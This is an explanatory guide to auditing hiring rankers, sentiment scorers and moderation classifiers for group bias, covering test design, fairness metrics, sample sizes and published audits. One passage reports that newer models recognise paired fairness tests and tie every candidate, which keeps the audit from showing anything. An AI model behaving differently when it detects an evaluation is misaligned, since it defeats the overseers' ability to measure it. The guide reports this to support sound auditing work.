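Names became the usual way to signal race in hiring tests after a 2004 field experiment, in which American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with equivalent résumés and Black-sounding names. Names are convenient because changing one leaves the person's qualifications the same. But a name rarely signals only one attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out.

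Parents' choice of name varies with their income and education, and with the decade. The Equity Evaluation Corpus includes Nancy among its European American names and Ebony among its African American ones. Most American women called Nancy are a generation older than most women called Ebony, so a gap between their scores could reflect race, age or class. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that their test names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but the perceived social class changed with race. Picking names from the same decade and background reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To test for age bias, it is better to state the age in the text or imply it with a graduation year.

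A model may also fail to connect a name with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 first names common among Black Americans, it guessed that the user was Black only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. Equal scores for two names may therefore mean only that the names were too weak a signal of group membership.

A different sign of race can give the opposite result. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and task, at least two signs gave clearly opposite results. A test that used only one sign disagreed with the majority of signs about a third of the time. The majority is not necessarily right, but an auditor should still use at least two signs and report the results for each separately.

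Removing the name doesn't hide the group either. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney, with no names and with English as the only language listed. They then made 31 versions of each, 620 in all, by changing a section on community activities and interests. One version was neutral, and the others hinted with varying strength at one of five backgrounds, such as Vietnamese or First Nations. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the hints were strongest, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the hints were faintest.

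A model that can infer a candidate's background does not necessarily use it when scoring. When the models scored the same résumés for suitability, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100.

### When the test itself looks like bias

Chen and Xiao also had the models choose between pairs of résumés. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé. They also tended to prefer a résumé with the extra section to one without it. Under these conditions, one group was selected at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo comparison group, which looks like severe discrimination. The gap disappeared when the prompt allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then tied at least 94% of the pairs.

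However, an auditor should not allow ties just to remove such a gap. If the hiring product forces the model to choose, the order of the files affects real applicants. A preference for the first file would be arbitrary if the order were random, but it could favour groups whose surnames come early if the product listed applicants alphabetically.

Newer models can also recognise a paired test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the applicant's name. The models ranked all four equally every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models treat race fairly. When the researchers asked the models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias.

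The researchers disguised the test by giving the four candidates applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the list. Only 2% of the answers then described a fairness test. However, with this design, bias can be detected only by averaging over many rankings.

### Correcting a flawed pair

Suppose Ikram's auditor writes these two résumés, and the ranking software scores the first 0.84 and the second 0.78:

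- "Emily Carter. Bookkeeper, six years' experience. Ran payroll for a private dental practice. Treasurer of the Lakeside Tennis Club."
- "Ikram Haddad. Bookkeeper, six years' experience. Helped with payroll at a family grocery. Member of the Lakeside Mosque. Speaks Arabic."

The auditor meant to test the name but also changed five other things, any of which could have affected the gap of 0.06. Running payroll is more responsible work than helping with it, and a treasurer handles accounts while an ordinary member may not. The tennis club suggests money. Arabic is an extra skill, which might have raised the second score and hidden part of a bias.

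The corrected text keeps everything else the same:

- "[Emily Carter / Ikram Haddad]. Bookkeeper, six years' experience. Ran payroll for a dental practice. Treasurer of a local sports club."

The two names still differ in ethnicity, likely religion and how familiar they are to the model. The auditor should repeat the test with several names on each side, and describe any gap as a response to the names. To look at religion more directly, a second set can keep one name throughout and change only the organisation:

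- "Ikram Haddad. Bookkeeper, six years' experience. Ran payroll for a dental practice. Treasurer of a local [mosque / church / library group]."

The library group helps to show whether the mosque lowers the score or the church raises it.

Finally, the two versions should not appear together, because a prompted model might detect the test. The auditor can put one version among the 400 real applications, record its rank, then swap in the other version and run the same pool again.

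### Checks before the first query

Most mistakes in test texts are cheaper to find before any model has seen them.

1. **List every difference.** Compare the versions of each text automatically, including their length, reading level and swear words. Every difference should be intentional.
2. **Ask people what the signs convey.** Show each reader one version and ask for a guess at the writer's race, age and class. If the guesses about class differ as much as those about race, choose other names.
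3. **Check meanings and labels.** Native speakers of a dialect should confirm that both versions sound natural and mean the same thing. For texts with a right answer, the HateCheck rule of four annotators out of five is a reasonable minimum.
4. **Count who gets which text.** Each group should appear equally often with each base text and in each position. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names had landed on weaker applications. The apparent racial gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 when they compared like with like.
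5. **Add pairs with a known answer.** Include a pair that differs only in a hobby and another in which one bookkeeper is clearly better qualified. If the software cannot tell good bookkeepers from bad ones, equal scores across groups mean very little.
6. **Copy the product's format.** Besides the real prompt, this means its answer options and order of applicants. Decide in advance how to treat ties.
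7. **Try the analysis on invented results.** Put a gap of known size into made-up scores and see whether the calculation finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in their rankings, one of 0.50 came out as 0.48, but they could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

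## Choosing the measure and the sample size

After running the test texts through the system, the auditor needs a measure to turn the scores and decisions into a finding. Dev and colleagues define a bias measure as a metric applied to a dataset, so the same formula can measure different harms, such as wrongly flagged captions or missed insults, depending on the texts.

### The formulas

In this table, A is the group that may be worse off and B is the comparison group.

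| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) gap | FPR of A − FPR of B | How many more of every 100 harmless texts does the system flag in group A? |
| False positive rate ratio | FPR of A / FPR of B | How many times as likely is a harmless text from A to be flagged? |
| True positive rate (TPR) gap | TPR of A − TPR of B | Of every 100 cases that deserve the label, how many more or fewer get it in A? |
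| Signed error gap | average of (system's score − human reader's score) for A, minus the same for B | Does the system score A's texts lower than people do, compared with B's? |
| Selection rate | people selected / people who applied | What share of a group gets through? |
| Impact ratio | selection rate of A / highest selection rate of any group | How do A's chances compare with those of the most successful group? |
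| Share of the top k | members of A in the top k / k | Is A as common near the top of the list as among all applicants? |
| Paired gap | (b − c) / number of pairs | How often does changing only the sign of group membership cost a selection, after subtracting the times it gains one? |

In the last row, b is the number of pairs in which the system selects only B's version, and c is the number in which it selects only A's.

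**Moderation.** The false positive rate gap best matches Joel's complaint, which is about harmless captions. The auditor should also report the ratio of the two rates. If the system flags 0.2% of harmless captions by gay parents and 0.1% of those by straight parents, the ratio is 2 but the gap is one caption in a thousand. The true positive rate gap, measured on abusive comments, shows whether the system misses more of the abuse aimed at gay creators. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) combines the two gaps by taking the larger one, a measure called equalized odds. This helps in comparing models but doesn't show which kind of error caused the gap.

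**Sentiment.** Mireille's place on the app depends on an average score, so her auditor needs a measure that shows whether the errors are too high or too low. If the classifier scores reviews in African American English one point too low and other reviews correctly, the signed error gap is −1. Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high. If the app also alerts restaurants to complaints, the true positive rate gap for complaints also matters.

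**Hiring.** An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. For ranking software, the selected applicants are the top k, where k should be the number of files that recruiters open. Suppose 80 of the 400 applicants in Ikram's pool share her background, but only 2 of the top 20 do. The selection rate is 2.5% for her group and 5.6% for everyone else, so the impact ratio is 0.44. But a random draw would put two or fewer of her group in the top 20 about a fifth of the time, so the auditor needs results from many job openings.

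### When the measures disagree

The same decisions can pass one measure and fail another when the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that deserves the label. In an invented example, a job requires a certificate that 30 of 100 applicants in group A hold and 50 of 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders selected | 24 of 30 | 40 of 50 |
| Other applicants selected | 7 of 70 | 5 of 50 |
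| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 31% | 45% |
| Share of those selected who hold the certificate | 77% | 89% |

The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio is 31/45, or 0.69. The reason is arithmetic:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates must differ, unless the software selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it useless. Equalizing the selection rates would make the error rates differ instead. To select 45 people from group A, the employer would have to take at least 15 without the certificate, which is 21% of the people in that group who lack it, compared with 10% in group B. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) cites research on such incompatibilities.

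Which measure to trust depends largely on whether the base rates are fair. If the law requires the certificate, equal error rates are a reasonable goal, though the employer may still want to know why fewer people in group A hold it. If "qualified" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, the difference in base rates may come from the managers' prejudice, and software with equal error rates would reproduce that prejudice.

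For moderation, Baldini and colleagues chose equalized odds, which allows the rate of toxicity to differ between groups of comments. Aiming for equal removal rates would be a mistake. If comments that mention religion really are abusive more often, a platform that removed the same share of them as of other comments would have to leave up abuse or take down harmless comments.

### The same scores at another threshold

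An earlier example had 1,000 harmless captions by gay parents and 1,000 by straight parents. Here are the results at one more threshold:

| Threshold | Flagged, gay parents | Flagged, straight parents | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 150 | 90 | 6.0 points | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 4.0 points | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 0.1 points | 1.2 |

The gap is widest at a threshold of 0.6, but the ratio is highest at 0.8, so a company that could choose both the threshold and the measure could get the result it wanted. The auditor should choose the measure in advance, test at the threshold in use, and then try nearby thresholds. The choice of cut-off in a hiring ranking can change an audit's result in the same way.

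Retraining can also change the gap. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. For one large model, accuracy averaged over toxic and harmless texts stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the equalized odds gap for posts that mention religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. An audit of last year's version is therefore little evidence about this year's, even if the accuracy is the same.

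### How many applicants or texts

Suppose an employer's software selects 12 of 100 applicants from group A and 16 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75, but chance could easily explain it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of 4 million real job applications, used a standard test for such gaps:

z = (s_B − s_A) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

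Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate of both groups together. The denominator is the typical size of a gap due to chance, so z is how many times that size the observed gap is. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the groups had equal chances.

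| Selected in A | Selected in B | Impact ratio | z | p-value | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.8 | about 0.4 | 0.37 to 1.50 |
| 120 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.6 | about 0.01 | 0.60 to 0.93 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups had equal chances. The smaller sample is consistent with both a ratio of 0.37, which would be a severe disparity, and a ratio of 1.50 in group A's favour, so it is not evidence that the software is fair.

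An auditor can avoid such an empty result by working out the test's power beforehand. Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap that really exists. If the true selection rates are 12% and 16%, a test with 100 applicants per group has a power of only about 13%. For the usual target of 80%, a good approximation is:

applicants needed per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / gap²

With p = 0.14 and a gap of 0.04, this gives an n of about 1,200. Halving the gap quadruples n. For false positive rates, n counts only the harmless texts, so if most of the sample is abusive, the total sample must be much larger than n.

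### Testing pairs

Paired tests need fewer texts. Imagine 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The software selects 500 of the versions with B's names and 470 of those with A's:

| | A's version selected | A's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **B's version selected** | 440 | 60 (b) |
| **B's version rejected** | 30 (c) | 470 |

The 910 pairs with matching outcomes contain no information about which name the software prefers. McNemar's test uses only the other 90 and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would:

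(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (30 − 1)² / 90 ≈ 9.3

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 9.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The impact ratio is 470/500, or 0.94, so the software would pass the four-fifths rule even though it treats the names differently. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared 500 of 1,000 with 470 of 1,000, the p-value would be 0.18 and the difference would look like chance.

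For 80% power, the number of pairs needed is roughly 8 × (share of pairs that disagree) / gap². Here that is 8 × 0.09 / 0.03², or 800 pairs. With unpaired résumés, the auditor would need about 4,400 per group. If fewer than about 25 pairs disagree, the auditor should use the exact version of the test. For scores, such as Mireille's, the auditor can use a paired t-test on the differences instead.

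A statistically significant difference can still be small, so the auditor should report its size beside the p-value. Here, group A received 30 fewer selections per 1,000 applications because of these names.

### The four-fifths rule

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the 0.8 cut-off to California guidance from 1972. Watkins and Chen found no official reason for the number, only an account that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The state's enforcement staff could divide one rate by another but could not run significance tests.

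Federal agencies included the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The EEOC, which enforces US employment discrimination law, issued *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) with four other federal bodies. The document calls the rule a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcers' attention to serious discrepancies, and it allows exceptions for ratios both above and below four-fifths. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black hiring rate to the white rate is 0.75. But with one more Black hire and one fewer white hire, the Black hiring rate would be higher, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact without other evidence. Auditors can try the same one-person swap on any result from a small sample.

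The document illustrates the opposite exception with a ban on applicants with arrest records that excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are 2.5 times as likely to be excluded. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact because the figures come from large national samples.

The example shows that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of selections, a problem Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in an earlier version of the 2024 paper. This makes the rule a poor fit for moderation. If a platform leaves up 99% of harmless captions by straight parents and 97% of those by gay parents, the ratio is 0.98, but the gay parents' harmless captions are three times as likely to be removed.

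The statistical criticism is nearly as old as the federal rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated that the rule often finds a disparity where none exists and often misses real ones. For example, if two groups of 100 both have a true selection rate of 14%, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about half the time. With 1,000 in each group, this happens about 4% of the time. The agencies replied in 1979 that in small samples, a significance test would miss even large real differences. Both points are correct, which is a reason to report the ratio and its range together.

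Watkins and Chen's main objection is that fairness software labels the ratio "disparate impact", the name of a legal inquiry in which the ratio plays only a minor part. Courts give more weight to significance tests. Some formulas also change the comparison group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, for example, divides by the rate of a "privileged" group, whereas the original rule divides by the highest rate. If the software selects 13% of Black, 15% of white and 20% of Asian applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.87 when divided by the white rate and 0.65 when divided by the Asian rate.

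A pass also means less when the supplier designed the product to pass. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes suppliers that build the rule into their software as a constraint. The EEOC planned in July 2026 to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), though the statute behind them is unchanged.

### Many comparisons

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the system is perfectly fair. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false alarms. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 / m. That result and all those before it count as findings. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04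 and 0.05, so three results count, compared with four without the correction.

Pooling all the data into one test avoids false alarms but can hide real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on online games instead of texts. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold. But of 772 positions tested separately, 17.6% had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 10.6% still did. The researchers use the corrected figure but note that the uncorrected one may matter just as much in law, since a regulator may investigate a single employer.

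### Texts from the same source

All the formulas so far assume that each result is independent of the others. If Joel's auditor collects 1,000 captions from 20 gay creators, 50 from each, that assumption fails, because one person's captions share a style, a subject and favourite words. A rough correction is:

effective sample size = number of texts / [1 + (texts per source − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 captions are worth about 170 independent ones. Five captions from each of 200 creators would be worth about 710.

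Sentences built from templates cause the same problem. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has thousands of sentences but only eleven templates. In hiring data, related results often come from the same applicant. Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so five rejections of one person are not five separate pieces of evidence. Auditors can account for this with a bootstrap, in which they draw whole creators, templates or applicants at random, with replacement, recalculate the gap a few thousand times and see how much it varies.

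### Small and intersecting groups

The 1979 document does not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women, on the theory that a procedure that is fair by race and by sex is unlikely to harm a combination of the two. However, software can select at equal rates by race and by sex and still disadvantage a subgroup. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software selects 10 Black women, 30 Black men, 30 white women and 10 white men. The selection rate is 20% for Black people, white people, women and men, but Black women are selected at a third of the rate of Black men.

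Broad categories can also hide differences between subgroups in moderation. For a BERT classifier, Baldini and colleagues measured an equalized odds gap of 0.18 for comments that mention any religion, 0.20 for those that mention Muslims and 0.06 for those that mention Jews. Most such subgroups made up well under 1% of the data, and they reported only those with at least 100 test comments.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the system flags none of 15 harmless captions by Black lesbian mothers, its true false positive rate for them could still be as high as 18%. An auditor cannot enlarge a real applicant pool, but can write more paired texts or collect more captions. If that is impossible, the auditor should report the range of plausible error rates and treat the result as inconclusive.

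### When group membership is unknown

Companies often don't know who belongs to which group. Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect their results to understate the number of people affected.

The alternative is to infer group membership from names, addresses or dialect. Sap and colleagues inferred it from the dialect of tweets. Random errors in the guesses make the groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, the true selection rates were 12% and 16%. If the groups are of equal size and the guesses are right 80% of the time, the people labelled A are a mixture of both groups, with a selection rate of 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 16% = 12.8%, and those labelled B have a rate of 15.2%. The impact ratio rises from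 0.75 to 0.84, which is enough for the software to pass.

Non-random errors can instead exaggerate a gap. If the guessing tool recognises only the Black applicants with distinctive names, and the ranking software penalises the same names, the audit will overstate the gap for Black applicants as a whole. The auditor should therefore check the guesses against a sample of people who have stated their group, and report the accuracy for each group.

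Some guesses can also endanger the people they are about. A platform that infers which of its users are gay has created a list that could leak. Joel's auditor can ask creators to volunteer this information, or can sort captions by what they mention, as Baldini and colleagues did because they knew nothing about the writers. Sorting captions measures how the system treats posts about gay families, whoever wrote them. For Ikram, a voluntary form that the recruiter never sees is better than a guess from her surname. The auditor should then compare the selection rates of applicants who filled it in and those who did not, because a large difference would mean that the volunteers don't represent the other applicants well.

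## Testing a content moderation classifier

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of bias in moderation. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "that is likely to make you leave a discussion". The test used templates to produce about 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, with interchangeable identity terms, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great".

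Companies such as Amazon and Google now sell moderation as a service. An auditor can send a text and get back one or more scores, but cannot see the training data or the parameters. The auditor can still test the service. She settles on a policy, chooses texts, sets a threshold, queries the service, compares the errors by group, and then looks for the words that affect the scores. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five services in much this way, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024.

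### Fixing the policy

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the rule the service is supposed to apply. The policy for Llama Guard 3, an open moderation model from Meta, defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. By the reasoning in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a gay man who proudly uses an anti-gay slur for himself does not break that rule. The policy for ShieldGemma, a similar model from Google, forbids racial slurs but allows positive mentions of a protected group, so a reclaimed racial slur could be either forbidden or allowed. Joel's auditor should use the platform's own rules and write down, before the first query, how they treat reclaimed slurs, quotations and jokes.

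The auditor then has to match the rule to the service's categories. Google's service returned 16 scores, for subjects including religion, health, politics and finance as well as insults. A high score for "religion & belief" does not make a post hateful. For each dataset, Hartmann and colleagues chose the best-fitting categories from each service and used the highest score among them. A platform that removed every post with a high score in any category would probably make more mistakes than they measured.

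### Texts, threshold and queries

The four datasets in the audit cover different kinds of hate. Civil Comments contains long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hate in both is mostly open. SBIC, a collection of real posts, and ToxiGen, written with the help of a language model, contain more coded hate, which attacks a group without using slurs.

About half the texts in each dataset were hateful. This gives the auditor plenty of both kinds to measure, but most posts on a platform are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags. On Civil Comments, Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless comments and missed 20.9% of hateful ones. If 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 comments were hateful, the same rates would give 791 correct flags and 3,267 wrong ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

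An outside auditor who does not know the platform's threshold should report results for several thresholds. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, shows why with toxic-bert, a free BERT classifier fine-tuned on comments that Jigsaw published. The model gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a toxicity score of 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim man 0.90. A platform with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second sentence. At 0.6 it would flag both, and at 0.95 it would flag neither.

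Perspective accepted one text per second, so 50,000 comments would take about 14 hours. The supplier may change the model during that time, and several of the five services did not publish which version was running. To detect any change, the auditor should record the date of every query and send a fixed sample again at the end. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main tests after a few months and got consistent results.

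### Error rates by service and group

Each cell of this table shows the false positive rate, followed by the false negative rate, which is the share of hateful texts the service missed.

| Service | Civil Comments (open hate, long) | HateXplain (open hate, short) | SBIC (coded hate, real) | ToxiGen (coded hate, partly synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
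| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

One of OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen is doubtful. With half the texts hateful, its false positive and false negative rates would mean an accuracy of 80.6%, but Hartmann and colleagues report 70.3%. That accuracy would fit a false negative rate of about 54%.

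The services tended to flag too many harmless texts when a dataset was full of open hate and to miss too many hateful texts when the hate was coded. On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, Perspective almost never flagged a harmless text but missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

The figures for single groups could be far worse than the overall figures. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Its highest false positive rate for any group was 99%.

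Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. But AUC calculated on one group's texts doesn't reveal a bias that raises all their scores equally. If a service added 0.3 to the score of every caption about gay people, their order would stay the same, and so would the AUC for those captions. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed a "pinned" AUC, which mixes the group's texts with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. In that mix, harmless captions about gay people would score higher than some hateful texts about other people, and the AUC would fall.

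On Civil Comments, the pinned AUC for texts about LGBTQIA+ people was 86% for Perspective, 85% for Amazon, 72% for OpenAI and 60% for both Google and Microsoft. All five did better on texts about women. But on HateXplain, three did better on texts about LGBTQIA+ people than on texts about women. Joel's auditor can't assume from one dataset that his group is the worst served, and needs to test on texts that resemble the platform's own.

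These rates don't measure what happened to anyone's posts, because the platforms that buy a service choose their own thresholds and may have people check the flags. Gabani's *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds little public evidence about language models in live use for such work, and attributes this to the risk that publishing it would help people evade the models.

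### Flag rates and errors

The service that does worst on one measure can do best on another. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four closed classifiers, from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw and Clarifai. For each classifier, it compared the share of comments flagged for a majority group, such as heterosexual people, with the share flagged for the corresponding minority groups. The gaps were widest for sexual orientation. For OpenAI's service, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

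Google's service came out as the fairest of the four, with gaps close to those of a program that flags comments at random. This is consistent with the other audit because of how Achara and Chhabra counted flags. They treated a comment as flagged if any category scored 0.5 or more, and because Google has many categories, it flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did. A service that flags nearly everything has almost no gap between groups. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, Google's gaps widened and Perspective's narrowed.

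Flag rates can also differ because the comments about one group are more abusive. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this by separately comparing only the comments that another classifier had rated as negative about the group. To investigate Joel's complaint, though, the auditor needs labels that show which captions were harmless.

### Finding the words behind a score

Once the auditor has found a gap, paired tests can show whether a group's name causes it. Hartmann and colleagues swapped 34 terms, such as "gay" for "straight" and "Muslim" for "Christian", in Dixon's sentences and in posts from HateXplain. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, but "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, so an auditor who tested only the broader label would have missed most of the problem.

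Terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few hateful texts about Latino people. This would also explain why some services missed more of the hate aimed at Latino and Asian people.

Google's service showed no large gap between "Muslim" and "Christian", although it had made many errors on texts about religious groups, possibly because it reacts to religion in general. Both versions of a sentence would then score too high, and a paired test cannot detect an error that affects both texts equally.

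A second method can find words that the auditor did not think to swap. It hides words in a text and records how the score changes. Because the effect of one word can depend on the others, the method averages over every order in which the words could appear:

Shapley value of a word = average over all orders of (score once the word is shown − score just before)

Suppose two words matter in one of Joel's captions, "gay" and "dads". The service scores the caption 0.10 with both hidden, 0.50 with only "gay" showing, 0.15 with only "dads" showing and 0.60 in full. "Gay" adds 0.40 if it is revealed first and 0.45 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. The value for "dads" is 0.075, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.50.

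A caption of 20 words has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so the calculation requires many queries. Hartmann and colleagues applied it only to texts that the services had misclassified, and still needed more than a million queries. This took two weeks of continuous querying with Perspective and Microsoft's service.

In the wrongly flagged texts, the words that raised scores most included "gay", "Muslim" and "queer" alongside ordinary insults. In the hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores. The calculation left out correctly classified texts, so it does not show how often a service correctly classifies texts containing these words.

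Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones to find out what kinds of text caused the errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags and 6% of Perspective's. Speech against hatred, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it, made up 6% to 9% of every service's wrong flags. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's wrong flags and none of Google's. But these are shares of each service's own errors, so Google may also wrongly flag reclaimed slurs but make so many other mistakes that none appeared in the sample. Coded hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed texts.

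### How people write about themselves

Joel's captions may differ from posts about gay people in general. Tests of how classifiers handle writing by members of a group have mostly covered dialect and reclaimed slurs.

Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the first set and 0.148 for the second, or about 1.9 times as high. The average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high for the first set. At every threshold except the extremes, the model would flag more tweets in African American English than in Standard American English.

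This is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because the tweets were not translations of each other and the two sets may differ in subject and rudeness. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless when calculating false positive rates. A program, not a person, had also classified each tweet's dialect. Still, the result agrees with the earlier experiments in which annotators' labels passed on a bias against the dialect.

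Dorn, Kezar and colleagues studied gender-queer speech in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues summarise the results in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), saying that the detection systems performed worst on texts by members of the communities they are meant to protect.

Stranisci and colleagues found a related pattern in how three open moderation models treat sentences that mention transgender people, regardless of who wrote them. The sentences came from web pages, and at least one simpler filter had already flagged each of them. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively.

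### The end of Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat many of these tests on Perspective, the service they have used most, because it closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw will not directly help customers move to a replacement. Some customers have already moved. On the support forum of Discourse, whose plug-in sent posts to Perspective, a reply recommends a newer feature that uses a language model instead and that each community can adapt to its needs.

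A site that switches from Perspective to another model should recheck its threshold, because a score of 0.7 may correspond to a different level of rudeness in the new model. While Perspective still works, the site should run the same few thousand posts through both systems and save the results. Without them, nobody will be able to tell later whether the switch made moderation better or worse for a particular group.

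Chance and Chang tested how well possible successors handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a slur for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory, after being told to assume that the writer belonged to the group. The test covered four general models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation, including OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with Perspective as the baseline.

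The audit measured agreement with the annotators' majority as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the slur for women. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, scored 0.04. The systems built for moderation were not consistently better than the general ones.

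Accuracy alone would hide how poor these results are. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both with extra instructions. WildGuard, a model designed to judge requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post. That result is stronger evidence of the danger of reusing it on social media than of its quality at its intended task.

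With 100 posts per slur, a measured share can easily be off by ten percentage points, so small differences between systems mean little. The models also date from about 2024, so the audit does not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. A platform that plans to use one of the newer models should run the same test on it.

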